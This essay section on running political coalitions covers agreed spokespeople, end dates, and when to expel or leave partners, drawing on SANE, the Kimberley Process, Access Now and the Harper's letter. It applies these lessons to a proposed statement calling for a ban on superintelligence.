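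The idea that members tolerate this sort of delay better than surprises is based mostly on practitioners' experience, though one older case also supports it. In the 1960s, American supporters of activists in Northern Ireland sometimes learned of their partners' protests from the newspaper, and poor communication was one reason the coalition eventually collapsed.

### Agreed spokespeople

For a left–right statement, the obvious arrangement is two spokespeople, one from each side, who may explain the text but not add to it. Everyone else speaks only for themselves. Members also need a way to correct a spokesperson who goes too far. Van Dyke and Amos describe an interfaith coalition that held accountability sessions, in which grassroots supporters questioned the coalition's representatives about their intentions. These sessions helped keep the staff's thinking in line with the members'. In another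 alliance, community groups left representing workers to the unions, which seems to have helped the two sides stay together.

Some research supports central control more generally. William Gamson compared 53 protest groups and found that those with a clear hierarchy were better at avoiding splits. But according to Kretschmer, local activists stay committed when national leaders don't control them too tightly. Using paid staff as spokespeople can also affect volunteers. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, compared the umbrella organisations of three large peace campaigns and argued that professionals can discourage volunteers, replace them or help them, and often do more than one of these.

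A coalition that limits who may speak for it and publishes the list can credibly deny a famous signer's claim to speak for everyone, because reporters can check the list. The rule will annoy ambitious members, and it won't stop reporters from naming a text after its most famous signer, as they did with Elon Musk and the pause letter.

### An end date

Van Dyke and Amos mention an American antiwar coalition that dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its Democratic supporters had seen Republican leaders as the problem. When members drift away like this, whoever stays keeps the name, the mailing list and the reputation, and can easily use them for something the original members never discussed.

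Partners can also become incompatible without changing their minds. Feminists for Life had worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and on violence against women. After the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*, abortion became central to American feminism, and a feminist group that opposed abortion had more and more trouble finding partners. A fixed renewal date gives members an occasion to notice such a change and lets a member leave by not renewing instead of publicly resigning.

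Temporary alliances are common. Convergence, a magazine for organisers on the left, estimates that about 45% of social, racial and economic justice coalitions are informal, often one-time arrangements. ORS Impact also describes coalitions of convenience that disband after achieving a single aim.

The best argument against giving a coalition an end date comes from the peace movement. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, helped lead the campaign against nuclear testing in the 1950s. Most of that movement disbanded after the Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but SANE survived and helped when a new movement formed in the late 1970s. If SANE had closed on a set date, the later activists would have had less to start with. But relationships can outlast an organisation. Past collaborations and the connections of just five activists explain which groups joined Win Without War, a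 coalition against the invasion of Iraq. An end date also lets opponents wait for the coalition to expire, so a date when members must choose whether to renew it is usually better than one when it closes automatically.

### A superintelligence ban with the rules added

Suppose a group starts with the sentence "Governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence." Almost anyone who worries about AI could sign it, and almost anyone who wants a new AI law could use it. With the rules added, the text might read:

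> National governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should last until an independent scientific panel finds that people can reliably control such AI and the national legislature votes to allow it. We take no position here on less capable AI, data centres, trade with China or any candidate for office. Nobody may use our names or contact details for anything else without our written consent. This statement expires on 31 December 2028 unless we renew it.

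The invitation would name the drafters, the two spokespeople, and the funders, with the amount each funder had given. It would also promise that no funder's share, including staff time, would exceed one third after the first year. The signers would not form an organisation. The date falls just after the next presidential election, so a new administration could not automatically inherit the signers' support.

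Each addition lets signers object to certain uses of their names, and also gives somebody a reason not to sign:

| Attempted use | What rules it out | Who might refuse to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming support for a permanent ban that covers human-level AI | The definition and the conditions for lifting the ban | People who oppose superintelligence on principle |
| Presenting limits that rise over time as what the signers wanted | A prohibition until both conditions are met | AI company staff who want to keep building |
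| Backing licences that mainly burden small or open-weight developers | No position on less capable AI | Unions and parents' groups worried about today's products |
| Claiming support for a chip embargo | No position on trade with China | People who want to stop China first |
| Listing the signers in an election advertisement | No position on candidates, and consent | Politicians who plan to campaign on the ban |
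| Emailing the signers about a data-centre protest | Consent to use contact details | Groups that joined to find recruits |

Under the one-sentence version, Sanders and Greg Casar could fairly say that their bill proposed the ban on superintelligence that every signer wanted. Under the longer version, a signer such as Brendan Steinhauser could answer that he had agreed to something narrower. He could still endorse the bill, but only he could make that decision.

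The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore might be harder to keep. He signed FLI's 2025 statement despite his moral objections to superintelligence, perhaps because he didn't expect anyone to meet its vague conditions. It is easier to imagine a scientific panel and a vote meeting the conditions. Bannon might object to the line on China, because his demand for a quarantine would fit less well with a text that declares itself neutral than with one that doesn't mention China. Sanders could have the same problem with his treaty.

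If Lorenz is right about the value of having different kinds of supporter, losing a few hundred individuals would matter much less than losing every church. The organiser should therefore show a draft to one or two people from each constituency first and find out which clause, if any, they can't accept. The organiser can reconsider a clause if all the churches object to it, but can probably find another pastor if only one objects.

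An organiser could also measure how many signers it would lose by using the full text instead of the single sentence. It could randomly divide 400 possible signers into two equal groups, send one group the sentence and the other the full text, tell both that these are drafts, and compare how many would sign. Groups of that size would usually be enough to detect a fall in acceptance from 50% to 35%. Some recipients would tell each other what they had received, so the organiser would have to be ready to explain the experiment.

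Several uses would remain possible whatever the result. A newspaper could still call the text Bannon's statement, and an opponent could quote his other opinions beside a scientist's name. A senator could say, correctly, that the list shows how worried people are about AI. In practice, the only way to enforce the consent clause would be to complain publicly. The organiser could make complaints more effective by keeping a page listing every use the signers had approved, so that a legislator's staff could check a claim in a minute.

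Under the new wording, AI companies could also try to capture the scientific panel. Whoever appoints its members would have a large say in when the prohibition ends, so a company that wanted it lifted would have reason to influence the appointments. The statement could bar anyone with a financial stake in an AI company from serving, but that would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best and might deter some of them from signing.

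## When should a coalition exclude a partner, and when should a partner leave?

A partner may keep misusing a coalition's name even after the other members complain in public. They then have to exclude that partner, leave themselves, or put up with it. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. (Voice here means complaining to the organisation, not speaking in its name.)

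Hirschman gave the example of the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries first, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. Public money covered the losses, so the managers had little reason to care about the lost revenue.

A partner's complaints are more effective when it might leave. Suppose a coalition would lose 10 units of influence if a large union left, but only 3 by meeting the union's demand. If the coalition's leaders think the union will leave with probability *p* unless they meet the demand, they should meet it when 10*p* is more than 3, that is, when *p* is above 30%. A union that would obviously never leave has to rely on persuasion. Once a union has left, the coalition has already lost the 10 units and would gain nothing by meeting the demand unless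 the union might come back.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is the attachment that stops members from leaving at the first disappointment. It gives their complaints time to work.

### SANE and the communists

In May 1960, the anti-nuclear group SANE filled Madison Square Garden in New York. *Biggest peace rally in decade in New York* (Light, 1960) put the crowd at nearly 20,000. A few days earlier, investigators working for Senator Thomas Dodd had subpoenaed one of the organisers, according to *Communism and Anticommunism* (Falzone, 2012). Immediately after the rally, Dodd accused SANE of letting communists infiltrate it.

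The sociologist Nathan Glazer (1961), writing from inside the peace movement, described SANE's response in *The Peace movement in America, 1961*. The national committee replied that it resented the intrusion and could protect its own principles, then set out to remove communists and their sympathisers. The problem was mostly in New York, where a regional committee had chartered more than fifty local groups. Each group now had to apply for a national charter, which said that people whose party or political allegiance kept them from judging totalitarian nations by the same standards as other nations would "not be welcome as members".

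About 25 of the New York groups refused or were expected to refuse, and some of them set up a rival federation. Three people, including the chemist Linus Pauling, resigned from SANE's national boards and sponsoring committees. Others left for more radical groups such as the Student Peace Union.

The pacifist A. J. Muste opposed any alliance with communists but disagreed with how SANE tried to exclude them. He believed a group could keep communists out by stating its position plainly, and he was bitter that some of SANE's leaders had met a member of Dodd's staff. Glazer defended the screening because SANE could now recruit people who had refused to work with communists. But he partly agreed with Muste, and wrote that truthfulness about communism was far better protection than elaborate membership rules, though the rules might be necessary too.

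The screening didn't satisfy Senator James Eastland, who chaired the same subcommittee. In March 1961, he renewed the charge that communists had infiltrated SANE, relying partly on evidence from people it had already shut out. Nine of his 24 witnesses had chaired New York groups and had refused to answer questions about communist activity. The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland* reports SANE's reply that it had dealt with the matter the previous November by ending the old New York charters.

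EBSCO's history of SANE says that some members had communist affiliations, that congressional investigators eventually cleared the leaders, and that membership fell drastically. We can't tell how many left because of the screening and how many because of the Senate investigation. SANE kept its access to government. President Kennedy later sent its chairman, Norman Cousins, to talk to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and Peace Action, SANE's successor, credits those talks with leading to the 1963 test ban treaty. Cousins might have been less acceptable to Kennedy if he had fought Dodd, but this is a guess.

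SANE's rule had a reasonable purpose, because someone who secretly takes instructions from a party can't bargain honestly with other members, whatever the party believes. But Glazer thought few SANE members were under party discipline. He worried more about a larger number of people who had left the Communist Party or never joined it, and who still thought the Soviet Union better than the United States. They weren't deceiving anyone, but their presence put off other recruits. The leaders therefore used a rule about hidden control to remove people whose opinions were driving away supporters.

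### Global Witness and the diamond trade

In 1998, the campaign group Global Witness exposed the trade in blood diamonds, which paid for wars in Africa. It then helped create the Kimberley Process, launched in 2003, under which governments certify that their rough diamonds are not blood diamonds. More than 75 countries took part, and Global Witness was an official observer.

By 2011, Global Witness thought the Kimberley Process had failed to deal with diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and with Venezuela's open breaches of its rules. The worst case was Zimbabwe, where the army had seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed about 200 miners. In June 2011, Global Witness and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) walked out of a Kimberley meeting in Kinshasa. Governments in the scheme later authorised exports from two companies in Marange. According to Campbell's *Global Witness Leaves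 Kimberley Process*, that decision was the immediate reason Global Witness left on 5 December. In its announcement, Global Witness (2011) called the scheme "an accomplice to diamond laundering" because it allowed dirty stones to mix with clean ones.

The June walk-out was a fairly clear warning, but it didn't stop the authorisation. Perhaps the governments doubted that Global Witness would leave a scheme it had helped to found. Or perhaps they believed it would leave but cared more about the exports, in which case no threat from an observer would have been enough.

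The diamond industry answered with Hirschman's point about lost influence. Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011) quotes Eli Izhakoff, president of the World Diamond Council, as saying that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged." Some people outside the industry also thought the group had given up too early. Fair Jewelry Action's *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That* called the group's criticism "99% accurate" but argued that the Kimberley Process had enforcement power and that governments could still make it work.

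Izhakoff was right that leaving meant losing influence inside the scheme, but Global Witness limited that loss. It gave up its own seat and kept working with the other NGOs, who could still complain at meetings. It could also tell shoppers not to buy Marange diamonds, and call for laws requiring independent audits, without lending its name to the certificates. A member loses less influence by leaving a coalition if it has allies who will stay and object.

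An official could say that the governments had not misused the shared name, because the scheme had kept to its text. Its rules define conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that *rebel* movements use to pay for wars against legitimate governments, and the Zimbabwean army was not a rebel movement. Global Witness had joined for a broader purpose. In a statement after the Kinshasa walk-out, its founding director said the group had believed the scheme would break the link between diamonds and human rights abuses "once and for all", a goal that was not in the text everybody accepted in 2003.

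This weakens the charge of broken promises, but Global Witness still had good reason to leave. A shopper who sees a certificate probably assumes that no army killed miners to get the stone, and the support of a well-known human rights group made that assumption more natural. Global Witness couldn't correct that impression very convincingly while it remained an official part of the scheme.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

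Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. The Partnership brings technology companies and non-profits together to discuss good practice. When it joined, Access Now hoped to help set evidence-based standards and create ways to hold people accountable for harm to human rights. It also said that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards.

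In its resignation letter, Access Now thanked the Partnership for what it had learned, but said there was less and less for civil society to do there and that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. The members also disagreed so much that the documents they produced together were of little use to Access Now. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and VentureBeat (2020) reported that it had concluded the Partnership was unlikely to support one.

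Access Now left because it expected to achieve more elsewhere, at a time when more governments were willing to ban facial recognition. Nobody had deceived it or put its name to something it opposed, and it didn't attack any particular company in the letter. Expecting to achieve more elsewhere is a good reason to leave, because a small organisation has little staff time to spare. A less obvious drawback of membership is that a company can point to its meetings with human rights groups as a sign of good behaviour, even if it never does what they ask.

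Access Now's departure was unlikely to put much pressure on the companies, since they could keep selling their products without its approval. Access Now might have got more from them by asking for one specific change and setting a date to leave if they didn't make it. But the letter suggests that the two sides were too far apart for that to help. A company with a large facial recognition business would not give it up to keep one non-profit in the coalition.

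### The *Harper's* letter

In July 2020, *Harper's Magazine* published "A Letter on Justice and Open Debate", which defended free speech and criticised public shaming and intolerance of opposing views. About 150 writers, academics and activists signed it. According to Vice, the letter grew out of discussions between the essayist Thomas Chatterton Williams and a small group of other writers and professors. Most signers did not see the full list of names before publication.

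One of the signers was J. K. Rowling, whose recent comments on sex and gender many people considered transphobic. The author and trans activist Jennifer Finney Boylan apologised within hours for signing. "I did not know who else had signed that letter," she wrote, as quoted in Fox News' *At least 2 signers of liberal 'cancel culture' letter back away*. She had thought she was endorsing a well-meaning, if vague, message against internet shaming. The historian Kerri Greenidge said she did not endorse the letter, and the magazine removed her name.

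PinkNews (2020) reported accusations that the magazine had lacked transparency. The organisers did not tell Boylan something that mattered to her, but there is no evidence that they lied to her about it. They also couldn't have told the first signers who would sign later. But they could have sent everyone the final list a day before publication and let people withdraw. Somebody might have leaked it, and a few early withdrawals might have frightened others into leaving. Still, an organiser who expects many people to withdraw after seeing the list has a good reason to show it to them.

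Withdrawing after publication achieved very little. An unhappy member of a standing coalition can object at its meetings, but a letter is final once it is published. Greenidge could remove her name, but the press had already reported on the letter, and her withdrawal became part of the coverage.

### Does a signature endorse the other signers?

Malcolm Gladwell, who also signed, thought Boylan's complaint missed the point. In Fox News' *Gutfeld on the open letter against cancel culture*, he explains that he signed *because* the list included people he disagreed with. The letter was about tolerating opponents, so it made sense to sign it alongside some of them. The poet and essayist Katha Pollitt also disagreed with some of the signers and didn't mind sharing the list with them.

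The argument for open membership is that signers were asked to agree only on a text. If each signer could also veto the others, long lists would be almost impossible. A list of 150 people contains 11,175 pairs (150 × 149 / 2). Even if only one pair in a thousand included somebody who refused to appear beside the other, there would be about 11 such pairs. The problem would be worse for AI statements, whose organisers deliberately look for people who dislike each other's politics.

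Emily VanDerWerff, a critic at Vox who now writes as Emily St. James, made the opposite case. After her colleague Matthew Yglesias signed the *Harper's* letter, she told their editors that his signature made her feel less safe at work. She described him as a more nuanced thinker than his signature suggested and did not want Vox to punish him. But she objected that the signers included "several prominent anti-trans voices" and that the letter, in her view, contained hints of their positions. She also expected readers to "equate my positions with his", which would have extended the association with Rowling through Yglesias to a colleague who hadn't signed.

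It seems unfair to hold VanDerWerff responsible for Rowling's opinions, but VanDerWerff's point about the text is harder to dismiss. Readers have to work out what a vague sentence means, and the signers' names are evidence of that meaning. A letter against "intolerance of opposing views" means something different to a trans reader if one of the signers has just been criticised for her views on trans people. Michigan Public (2020) reported that, for some critics, Rowling's name took away from the letter's message altogether.

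Signers also can't easily claim that the other names are irrelevant, because people read open letters largely for the names. Boylan knew that Noam Chomsky, Gloria Steinem and Margaret Atwood had signed, and thought they were "good company", so she was relying on association when she joined. It would be inconsistent to accept credit for signing alongside Atwood but reject blame for signing alongside Rowling.

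Both arguments are partly right. A signature commits a person only to the text, so it is wrong to quote Rowling's opinions as if Boylan had endorsed them. But readers still learn something about whom a signer is willing to be associated with, and no disclaimer can change that. The experiments on association don't measure this drawback, but it probably shrinks as the text becomes more specific, because readers then rely less on the names to interpret it. For example, "Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months" means much the same thing whoever signs it.

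The association can also last for years. The Nation (2025) was still discussing the letter together with what individual signers later said. Some sympathisers thought from the start that the letter was a bad idea. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, who had lost a position after an outrage campaign from the right, agreed in *Harper's Letter* (2020) that the problem was real. But he considered the letter a stunt and had said so to friends who signed it. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, seems to have been less discouraged. She signed the *Harper's* letter and later helped draft the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signers disagree with one another at least as much.

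### Which grounds justify a break?

Excluding a partner should require a stronger reason than leaving. A member who leaves withdraws only its own name, so Access Now didn't have to prove that anyone had behaved badly. A coalition that expels a member damages that member's reputation and makes others wonder whether they will be next. About half of SANE's New York groups objected to the screening, and it is unlikely that communists ran all the groups that objected.

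Deception is the best reason to exclude a partner. The other members agreed to work with the partner because they believed something false, and they can't trust its promises to behave better. But members can expel a deceiver only if they control the coalition. Two groups left a child-safety coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it. They were right to resign, because they could not have expelled the coalition's only funder.

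A partner that uses the coalition's name for another aim may have made an honest mistake, so the other members should first ask for a public correction. They should exclude the partner if it refuses or does the same thing again. Before accusing a partner, they need to check the coalition's agreed text, as the Kimberley case shows. If the text permits what the partner did, members who object can try to change it, and may reasonably leave if they fail.

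Dislike is a poor reason to expel a partner. The other members usually knew the partner's opinions, or could have found them out, before they accepted its help. Expelling a disliked partner under outside pressure may also encourage more pressure. Eastland attacked SANE soon after it screened its members, although he might have done so anyway. If the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dropped Steve Bannon after a week of bad press, an opponent of the AI coalition could reasonably try to force out Susan Rice the same way.

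A disliked partner can harm the shared aim by keeping other people away. SANE's leaders thought this was happening to them, and they may have been right. A coalition that is considering expelling a partner should compare the supporters it expects to gain with everyone it would lose, including the partner's friends and people who object to expulsions on principle. Leaders can easily underestimate the losses, because people who stay away have often explained why, while members who would resign in protest haven't yet had a reason to say so. The coalition could also divide into separate organisations, as Humans First did, or work with the partner only on particular letters.

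It is easier to exclude a partner before they join. An organiser can leave someone off an invitation list without accusing them of anything, and few people will hear about it. FLI left the large AI developers off the list when it planned the New Orleans meeting. Once a partner has joined, the coalition should judge them on what they do afterwards and on anything important that they hid.

Members have the most influence before a text comes out, because the organiser still needs their names. A union that worries about Bannon could ask to see the final list of signatories and reserve the right to withdraw. Later, it could tell FLI privately that it will leave if anyone uses its signature to support the Sanders–Casar bill without asking. The threat is credible if the union's members oppose the bill, because the union would have to protect itself. FLI can easily avoid this by asking the union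 first.
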